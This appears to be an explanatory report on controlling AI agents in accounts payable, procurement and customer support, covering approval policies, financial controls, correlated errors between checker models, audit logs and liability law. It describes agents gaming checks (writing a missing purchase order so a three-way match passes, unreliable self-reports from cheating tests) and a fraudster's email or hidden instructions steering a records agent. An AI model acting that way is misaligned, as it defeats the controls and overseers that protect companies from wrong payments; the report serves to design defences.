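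These shortcuts make sense for a prototype, where a mistake does little harm. They are more worrying in an accounts department, where clerks may find an agent most useful for unfamiliar tax rules or contracts, which they are least able to check. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so developers elsewhere may work differently.

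### Low-risk tasks only, or readiness to intervene?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They advise organisations to start with little access and autonomy, increase them in steps, and reverse a step if the agent fails. They also want a person to approve every high-impact action in advance. Until security practices and standards mature, they would put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

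Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. It opposes rules requiring such approval because it expects them to slow work down without necessarily making it safer.

The agencies and Anthropic disagree less about approval than they seem to. The agencies ask for approval only of high-impact actions, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They disagree mainly about whether organisations should give agents consequential work at all. A strict reading of the agencies' advice would rule out the invoice agent, because it handles confidential prices and sends money.

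The evidence on fatigue supports Anthropic's view of routine approvals, since a person who approves hundreds of harmless requests is likely to miss the harmful one. But the company sells agents, and most of its evidence comes from programming, where users can test the result and often restore an earlier version. It accepts that the move from approval to monitoring may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Being ready to intervene also helps little once a payment has been made. The agencies' limit is safer for irreversible work, although people also make mistakes, such as paying incorrect invoices, and in their guidance the agencies don't compare the added safety with the cost of having people do the work.

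Increasing autonomy in steps is good advice on either view. The company with 2,000 invoices a day could begin by requiring approval for all of them, at $4,000 a day. In three days, clerks would check 5,400 ordinary invoices. Even if only one in 1,000 were wrong and clerks missed 30% of errors, they would have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A longer trial would also cover the end of the month, when the invoices may be different. If errors among the ordinary invoices were as rare and cheap as in the example, the company could stop requiring approval for them and check a sample of 90 a day. It should require approval again whenever errors in the sample become more common or more expensive, or when the company changes the model.

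## How do financial controls apply when agents do the work?

Companies can apply the same financial controls to agents as to employees, but most of those controls are designed for people who judge independently, work at human speed and can explain what they did. An agent may do none of these things, so the company has to compensate with software or keep a person at certain steps.

### Four controls and what they assume

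Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no single person or agent can complete it alone. In an accounts department, one employee might add suppliers, another approve invoices and a third release payments. A thief then needs an accomplice, who might refuse or report the plan, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest mistake. These protections depend on each person judging the case independently and having something to lose. Two agents can have separate user accounts but run on the same model, so one misleading invoice might fool both.

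Spending authority limits how much a person may commit to each purchase, such as $5,000 for a buyer and $50,000 for a manager. This works partly because people are slow. A buyer who makes ten purchases a day can spend at most $50,000 that day, but an agent that makes 1,000 could spend $5 million without breaking the rule, so the company also needs to cap the agent's total spending, as with refunds. In an invented example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), a procurement agent may pay for approved cloud services, up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Its ordinary login lets it review invoices and propose payments, but every payment needs a single-use authorisation for that exact transaction.

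In an independent reconciliation, someone who didn't make the entries compares them with another record. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a US body funded by five accounting, finance and audit associations, publishes widely used guidance on internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI process that recorded expected expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly expense. The accounting team found the gap when it compared expected and actual figures at month-end. A second agent that relied on the same invoice pattern might have missed it.

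An audit trail records who did what, when and on whose authority. Auditors who use it assume that each login belongs to one person, whom they can question about an odd payment. An agent can explain a payment too, but the cheating tests showed that its account of its own work is weak evidence.

### One agent with access to everything

PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that the biggest risk from finance agents is their authority, not the chance that they invent figures. An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments combines under one identity duties that financial controls have kept separate for decades.

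Suppose such an agent can also read email, and a stranger sends it a false invoice for $4,000 of consulting. The agent could then do the following:

1. It finds no such supplier on file, so it creates one with the bank details on the invoice.
2. It finds no purchase order, so it writes one for $4,000 of consulting.
3. It records that the company has received the service.
4. It compares the three documents, which all agree.
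5. It approves the invoice and releases the payment.

The three-way match passes because the agent wrote two of the documents from the third. This can happen even if the model isn't malicious or following planted instructions. If its job is to clear a queue of invoices and the system won't pay one without an order, writing the missing order is the kind of shortcut that agents took in the tests described earlier.

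The obvious remedy is to divide the work among agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate accounts-payable agents for validating invoices, proposing payments, making payments and reconciling suppliers' statements. This separates duties only if each agent has its own account and permissions. If the agents share one login with full access, an attacker who takes over any of them gets that access too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend building the roles into the system, for instance by separating agents that read from agents that act, and barring agents from changing their own permissions.

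People can also undo the separation of duties by changing an agent's instructions. A clerk who can edit those instructions and also approve the agent's output could tell it to treat one supplier's invoices as matched. COSO therefore recommends that the people who configure an AI system not approve or review its results. In its example, an agent posts reconciliations automatically when its confidence exceeds a set threshold. Changing that threshold requires approval from several people, a log entry and a check of sample postings afterwards.

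### How can two limited agents cause a wrong payment?

Suppose a company has two agents, each with only the access its job needs. The records agent reads suppliers' emails and can update their addresses and bank details, but it can't pay anyone. The payment agent can pay approved suppliers into the account on file, but it can't change suppliers' records.

A fraudster emails the records agent, poses as the company's chair supplier and says that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the account number. A week later, the real supplier sends an invoice for $6,000 that matches the order and the delivery. The payment agent pays it, and the money goes to the fraudster.

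Both agents stayed within their access rules and never exchanged a message. But the payment agent relied on a record that the records agent could change, so together they could send money to an account chosen by an outsider, which neither could do alone. The rule that the payment tool pays only into the account on file is therefore only as effective as the controls on changing that record.

The company should therefore control a change of bank details as strictly as a payment. An employee could phone the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the email, and the accounting system could hold all payments to the new account until the employee confirms it. Requiring two approvals at the payment stage would help less. In another example from *Provable Compliance*, two people must approve exactly the same file of bank payments. This prevents anyone from altering an account number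 between approvals, but both people could still approve a number that was wrong from the start.

### Finding dangerous combinations before launch

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before a company starts its agents. Under least privilege, the company checks what each agent can access. Under Parisel's "least autonomy", it also checks what each agent could reach through other agents it can influence. The method works like this:

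1. The company arranges its records and systems in a tree of divisions and departments, and lists what each agent can read, write or approve.
2. Software finds every pair of agents where one can write to a record that the other reads, or where the two can send each other messages.
3. It scores how widely the pair's access extends across the company. If the score reaches a threshold that the company has chosen, it draws an arrow from the agent with influence to the agent it can influence.
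4. It follows the arrows, including through intermediate agents, to find everything each agent might reach.

The score for two resources is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources (the whole company has depth 0), and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. If two agents share a record, their score is the highest *d* between any resource one can write and any resource the other can read.

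The company passes if no agent's combined reach exceeds a set limit, the company has explicitly allowed every arrow, and no agents form a prohibited combination. Parisel calls such combinations "collusion", although they require no intention. In one type, an agent can approve another agent's access and also influence it. In another, an agent can influence whoever approves its own access, for example by writing the evidence for the decision. The third type joins areas that the company wants to keep apart.

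Parisel applied the method to one invented company with ten agents. It flagged two pairs of agents as prohibited combinations, which a review of each agent alone would have missed because all four were within their individual limits. But Parisel built the example to contain those cases. The paper has no data from a real company, so it doesn't show how often the method would miss dangerous combinations or raise false alarms.

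Whether the software catches the bank-details fraud depends on its settings. In the invented company, the threshold is about 0.22, the score for a link between finance and engineering. Two finance departments score at most 0.06. If the records agent and the payment agent touched only finance records, the software would draw no arrow between them and would report no problem. To catch the fraud, the company would need a threshold below the pair's score, which would flag more harmless pairs. It would also have to specify in the software that the supplier file controls where payments go.

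The method also doesn't account for time or conditional approvals, so it can't show whether an employee phones the supplier before the payment. The calculation takes little compute, since 50 agents with 20 actions each produce at most 980,000 pairs of actions to compare. Keeping the list of permissions and approvals accurate is likely to be harder.

### Can a second agent check the first?

A company might have one agent process invoices and another check the results. Suppose the first agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and the checker independently misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.2% of invoices go through with errors. But if half the errors come from a blind spot the two agents share, the checker misses all of that half (1% of invoices) and a tenth of the other half (0.1%), so 1.1% go through with errors. For 2,000 invoices a day, that is 22 wrong payments instead of four.

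Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake when they judge the same claims:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With error rates of 2% and 10%, a correlation of only 0.21 raises the shared error rate from 0.2% to 1.1%.

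Measured correlations are about that high. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models on sets of true and false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' errors. At that value, 1.25% of the invoices would go through wrong. This is only a rough estimate, because the models judged short factual claims and were wrong far more than 2% of the time. The researchers also note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work.

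Choosing a checker from another developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found a correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs, but with another way of reading the same activity, the share was slightly higher for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company needs to test the pair it plans to use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors.

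Adding more checkers runs into the same problem. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. Their average correlation was 0.39, and the number of independent votes they were worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People disagree about many of the items, so the overlap could be smaller for invoices, which usually have a correct answer. But maths problems also have correct answers, and Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* 17 of 330 problems that all 67 models tested got wrong. That was more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A faulty answer key could explain some of the 17, since it makes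 every model look wrong.

A second check can still be useful. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 64 of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. The Claude model and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if they had missed errors independently.

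The gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. This fits Gorbett and colleagues' finding that accuracy matters more than model family. A company should therefore plant errors in its own invoices and choose the checker that catches the most. The checker should also open the original documents, because if it works only from the first agent's summary, it will repeat any misreading in it.

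### Which checks are more independent?

A check is independent to the extent that whatever misled the agent would not also mislead the check. By that standard, a different model is only a modest improvement on the same one:

| Check | What it shares with the agent | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second agent, same model | The model, and usually the documents | Anything the model tends to misread |
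| Second agent, different model | Some weaknesses, and usually the documents | Errors common to many models, or text planted in the documents |
| Fixed software rule | The company's records | A false record, or a case that no rule covers |
| Person with the original documents | The documents | Errors overlooked through haste or fatigue |
| Confirmation from the bank | Only the payment details | A wrong amount to the right supplier |

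A software rule only compares fields, so an instruction hidden in an invoice has no effect on it. But it would have approved the $6,000 payment to the fraudster, since the account number matched the supplier file. A bank that compares the name on the account with the supplier's name might have stopped the payment, because it has its own record of who owns the account. The bank can't know that four of the 40 chairs never arrived, so the company still needs the software rule to catch that.

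A person's independence as a checker depends on what they look at. A clerk who phones the supplier gets new information, which a clerk who only reads the agent's note before clicking "approve" does not. Kohli's results suggest that people's errors overlap less than models' errors. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of items, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. That comparison favours people, though, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators.

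COSO suggests comparing "independent AI models" as one way to validate results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The evidence on correlated errors supports involving a person when stakes are high. It also suggests that when stakes are moderate, a company would often do better to replace one of the approving agents with a software rule or a check against an outside record.

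### What does an auditor need from the logs?

An auditor who investigates a payment needs to know what happened, who or what authorised it, and what information the decision was based on. For an agent, that information includes the text the model received. In areas of significant impact, COSO recommends keeping the prompts, outputs, system instructions, model version, settings and plug-ins. It also recommends keeping a complete trail for every entry that an agent posts unattended, and attaching the reason for any human override to the transaction.

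The auditor can't recover this information later by running the agent again. The same prompt can produce a different action, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors point out, and the developer may have updated the model since. But keeping everything produces long, repetitive logs in which important entries are hard to find. COSO therefore advises companies to keep records in proportion to the significance of the process.

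The agencies also describe an invented case in which several agents handle a payment, the result is wrong, and nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused it. In the bank-details fraud, the logs might read as follows:

| Log | Entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Updated the supplier's bank account | The old account number and the email that asked for the change |
| Invoice agent | Invoice matches order and delivery, $6,000 | The bank account |
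| Payment agent | Paid $6,000 to the account on file | When and why the account changed |

Every entry is accurate, and none shows an error. The company may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks for its money. The auditor then has to notice that the account changed a week before the payment. Even then, the auditor can't tell whether the records agent misread a genuine email, acted on a fake one or followed hidden instructions, and each cause needs a different fix.

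One log for the whole process would solve much of this, if each entry included the supplier's number, the old and new values, and a link to the email. The agencies recommend unified logs of the exchanges between agents. In this case the agents never exchanged a message, so the log must also cover changes to the records they share. The agencies also advise against giving agents permission to write to the logs. Other software should record each action, so that an agent under an attacker's control cannot erase the evidence.

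### What do US rules on financial reporting require?

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the management of a US public company must report each year on whether its controls over financial reporting work. At many larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The duty is the same whether employees or agents do the work. *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), a paper for boards and finance chiefs by the consultancy Uniqus, lists access controls and separation of duties among the parts of Sarbanes-Oxley compliance that companies should reassess as they adopt AI.

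Most companies assess their controls against a framework that COSO issued in 2013. COSO released guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The framework sets authoritative expectations, and such guidance helps companies apply it (KPMG, 2026).

Under COSO's guidance, management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial-reporting control works. If an agent matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them after seeing only the agent's output, the company is relying on the agent. The company then needs to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an employee repeats the match on all or a sample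 of the entries and records the result, COSO doesn't count this as reliance and may expect less evidence.

The guidance seems generous in how it classifies sample checks, because a company that rechecks 90 of 1,800 invoices a day still depends on the agent for the other 1,710.

The company could avoid much of this work for the invoice agent by having the accounting system run the three-way match. The control would then be a fixed rule that an auditor can test with a few known cases and that doesn't change when the developer updates the model. COSO advises companies to consider whether conventional automation would be more reliable before they choose generative AI.

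A company can pass an audit of these controls even if its agent often pays the wrong amount, because the rules concern errors large enough to matter to someone reading the company's accounts. In the earlier example, the company still lost $3,100 a day after its clerks reviewed the risky invoices, or about $775,000 over 250 working days. A large company's auditor might reasonably treat that as too small to matter, so the company has to decide for itself how much loss to accept.

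## Who is responsible for an agent's actions, and what do the rules require?

The company that deploys an agent will usually be responsible to customers and suppliers for what the agent says and does, though it may recover part of any loss from its vendor. Few laws require a person to review an agent's actions, and those that do mainly concern decisions that seriously affect individuals, such as refusing a loan.

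### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after travel.

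In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a fare difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted every point. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust its web page more than its chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its site against another.

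Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Taken literally, this would have excused the airline for information from its human staff too. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and the case is best known for that argument. The tribunal called it "remarkable" and treated the chatbot as part of the website.

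The decision has little force as precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision and doesn't bind judges elsewhere. The tribunal decided the case on paper, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada gave no details of how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether it used a language model. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never submitted. A company with clear terms and better evidence might have a stronger defence.

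Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the tribunal's reasoning as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. Other countries may reach the same result under their own laws. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) think South African courts could plausibly adopt the tribunal's reasoning, though no reported case there has tested it.

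Because the claim depended on carelessness, a company that had tested its agent thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care and that some errors were unavoidable. But the tribunal also wrote that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, which weakens that defence. Later courts may have to choose between these positions, since even the best agents fail some test tasks.

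### Liability for what a system says

In June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich went further and held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams. The court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements", according to Heaton (2026) in *You can't blame the AI*. Google had argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument because it considered a confident, self-contained answer to be a statement in its own right.

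If other courts agree, a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" will give a company little protection. But Google planned to appeal, according to Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, so the ruling may not last. The case also concerned false claims about outsiders, whereas Moffatt was a customer who had relied on advice. Because Google both built the system and offered it to the public, the court did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer.

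### Liability for what an agent does

An agent can also commit a company to a contract. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which predates language models and lets software form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed its actions. A company therefore can't get out of a contract merely because its agent agreed to it without human review.

In the earlier procurement example, the agent was supposed to demand a discount of at least 2% for early payment. If it accepts 1% on $100,000 of purchases, the company saves $1,000 less than its minimum. The company would probably still be bound by the deal, because the supplier could not have known about the 2% rule. It might not be bound if the supplier knew that the agent had made a mistake, or had tricked the agent with hidden instructions.

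Singapore's highest court considered a similar problem in 2020, in *Quoine v. B2C2*. Trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court held that they were binding. It looked at what the programmer knew to decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake. That approach suits software that follows fixed rules, but is harder to apply to an agent whose developer, vendor and deployer each contributed to its behaviour and never foresaw the particular deal.

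None of these rulings concerns an agent that pays the wrong person. A company can usually demand the return of money it paid by mistake, but this rarely helps once a fraudster has emptied the account. In the bank-details fraud described earlier, the company's own software ordered the payment with valid credentials, so the company would probably bear the loss unless it could show that its bank or a vendor was at fault.

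In a US lawsuit against Workday, an HR software company, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Workday could therefore be directly liable, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

In the other case, Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to Amazon accounts at the account holders' request. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked the agent because Amazon had not given permission, and by June the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling holds, a procurement agent that logs in to a supplier's website could need permission from the supplier as well as from the company that uses the agent.

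### How can the loss be divided?

A retailer's support agent may involve three companies: the retailer, the vendor that sells the agent, and the developer of the underlying model. A customer will normally claim against the retailer. The retailer may then try to recover some of the money from the other two.

Agency law covers people who act on another's behalf, and courts are unlikely to treat an AI agent as a legal actor in its own right. According to PYMNTS's summary of its analysis, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed the agent authorised its conduct. A court could find that a retailer authorised its agent to issue refunds in general, even if one refund broke company policy.

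Someone harmed by an agent could bring a product liability or negligence claim against its vendor or developer, arguing that the agent was badly designed or lacked adequate safeguards. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim under it for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a customer who was refused a refund.

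California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that another company was partly to blame.

Contracts decide much of how a business and its vendor split the losses an agent causes. Suppose a retailer pays its vendor $60,000 a year under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a fault in the vendor's software causes $500,000 of wrong refunds, the retailer can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor and bears the other $440,000. The contract doesn't bind customers or regulators, so the retailer can't tell a customer to claim from the vendor instead. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

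Insurance can cover some of the loss, depending on the type of policy. General liability insurance typically covers injury, property damage and some claims such as defamation. Bad advice to a customer usually falls under professional liability insurance, and a payment to a fraudster usually falls under crime insurance, often with a lower limit. Since January 2026, US insurers can add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A few specialists sell cover for AI errors, including Armilla, a Canadian company that began offering it through Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025.

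### Should the deployer bear the loss alone?

One argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it chooses the agent's job, tools and limits, and keeps the savings. A model developer doesn't know whether a retailer has capped refunds at $50 or left them unlimited. According to Heaton, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that an AI agent should count as an agent of whoever deploys it. They compare AI-written summaries with those by human writers, for which a company would be liable. If deployers weren't responsible, a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. Under this rule, customers also know which company to claim from and don't have to work out which supplier caused the error.

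The case for sharing liability is that the deployer can't inspect or repair the model. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that the companies that make chatbots should be responsible for the harm they cause. Liability would give developers a stronger reason to fix faults that affect many deployers at once. In the earlier refund example, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 10% cost one retailer an extra $3,200 a month, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. If a model update did this to 500 such retailers, together they would lose $1.6 million a month.

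The deployer, rather than the vendor, should compensate the customer first, because a customer should not have to investigate a supply chain. But this is a weak reason to make the deployer bear the whole loss. If a vendor changed the model without warning or concealed a known fault, the deployer should be able to recover the resulting loss from the vendor. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get such a term in its contract, so letting contracts alone decide how losses are divided favours large vendors.

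### Customer support: disclosure and access to a person

California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and protects customers who live in California. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), such a company must not present a chatbot as human. During business hours, it must also give customers a simple way to ask for a person. It then has to make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

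- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes
- give the customer a specific appointment within one business day

The company must also try to keep any single wait after that to 15 minutes and total waiting time to an hour. Penalties are up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If a court counted each customer as a separate violation, 100 of them could cost $995,000. But only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a company meets the good-faith test by using commercially reasonable standards designed to comply. The law exempts hospitals' healthcare communications and lines used only between businesses.

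This law gives customers the right to be transferred to a person, but it doesn't require the company to review what its agent does. Customers can ask for a person if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but they have no reason to if it refunds too much. The law could still change how companies design their agents. Salesforce's agent once kept trying to help after a customer asked for a person, and an agent that did this now could put a large retailer in breach. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handoff into their products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

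Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty falls on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A retailer that buys a finished chatbot is normally only a "deployer", but one that builds its own chatbot for use under its own name is also the provider.

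Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company can't meet its duty to disclose AI by putting a notice in its terms and conditions or calling its chatbot an "assistant". It need not disclose the AI if an employee properly reviews an AI-written reply and sends it personally, but the duty remains if an employee merely could step in. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

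### Finance: strict rules for credit, few for invoices

The AI Act has stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. The list of these uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. Matching invoices, paying suppliers and reconciling accounts aren't on the list. Draft Commission guidelines would also usually leave out systems for detecting money laundering, according to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*.

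The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The rules cover a system already in use by that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer such as a lender must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system.

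A lender could let its agent decide most loan applications without human approval, provided that its staff were really able to monitor the agent and intervene. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. An employee who simply follows the score may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction.

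Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to agents:

| Regulator | Position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms | In December 2025, listed agents acting without human approval as a risk and suggested that firms consider where to keep a person involved | Guidance, with no new duties |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | In September 2025, said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones | Existing rules are binding |
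| Monetary Authority of Singapore | In November 2025, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that cover agents | Proposal for guidance |

Under existing UK rules, named senior managers are accountable for their parts of the business, and firms must try to achieve good outcomes for retail customers. If a bank's agent repeatedly gave customers harmful advice, regulators could act against the bank and the responsible manager even without a rule about agents.

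### Procurement: ordinary contract law

Neither the AI Act nor California's AB 1609 has a rule specifically for procurement agents. The AI Act's high-risk list does not include negotiating with suppliers, and AB 1609 covers only individual customers. A company's main legal constraint is therefore ordinary contract law, which can hold it to a bad deal.

The EU's disclosure duty applies when an agent negotiates with a person, such as a supplier's sales manager. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, but the European Commission interprets this as also requiring the agent to reveal whom it is acting for. The duty doesn't cover messages between two agents if they aren't meant to reach a person. If the provider can't tell in advance whether a person will be involved, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever a person's involvement is reasonably likely.

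### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's IMDA introduced a more detailed framework for agents in January 2026. It covers all three business functions and has four parts: companies should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain responsible for their agents under existing law.

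IMDA's guidance is more specific than the AI Act about when to involve a person. It advises companies to require approval at important points, such as before an irreversible payment, and to check whether human oversight is working. It also recommends that contracts with developers and vendors set out who is responsible for what. A company could use these recommendations and the six cyber security agencies' joint guidance as checklists. Neither document imposes penalties, though a court might consider such guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

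### Which uses have no specific duty of human review?

The EU and California laws described above leave most common uses of task-specific agents without a specific duty of human review:

| Use | Is there a specific duty of human review? |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | No, but large companies must offer Californians access to a person |
| Granting or refusing an ordinary refund | No, with the same right of access |
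| Negotiating with suppliers | No |
| Matching and paying invoices | No, although financial-reporting controls may apply |
| Deciding whether an individual gets a loan | Yes in the EU, but not approval of every decision |

Other laws can apply to particular companies or cases. A decision about a $40 refund is unlikely to affect a customer seriously enough to fall under the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions. But if a bank's fraud-detection agent froze a customer's only account, the customer might be able to demand human intervention, even though the AI Act doesn't class fraud detection as high-risk.
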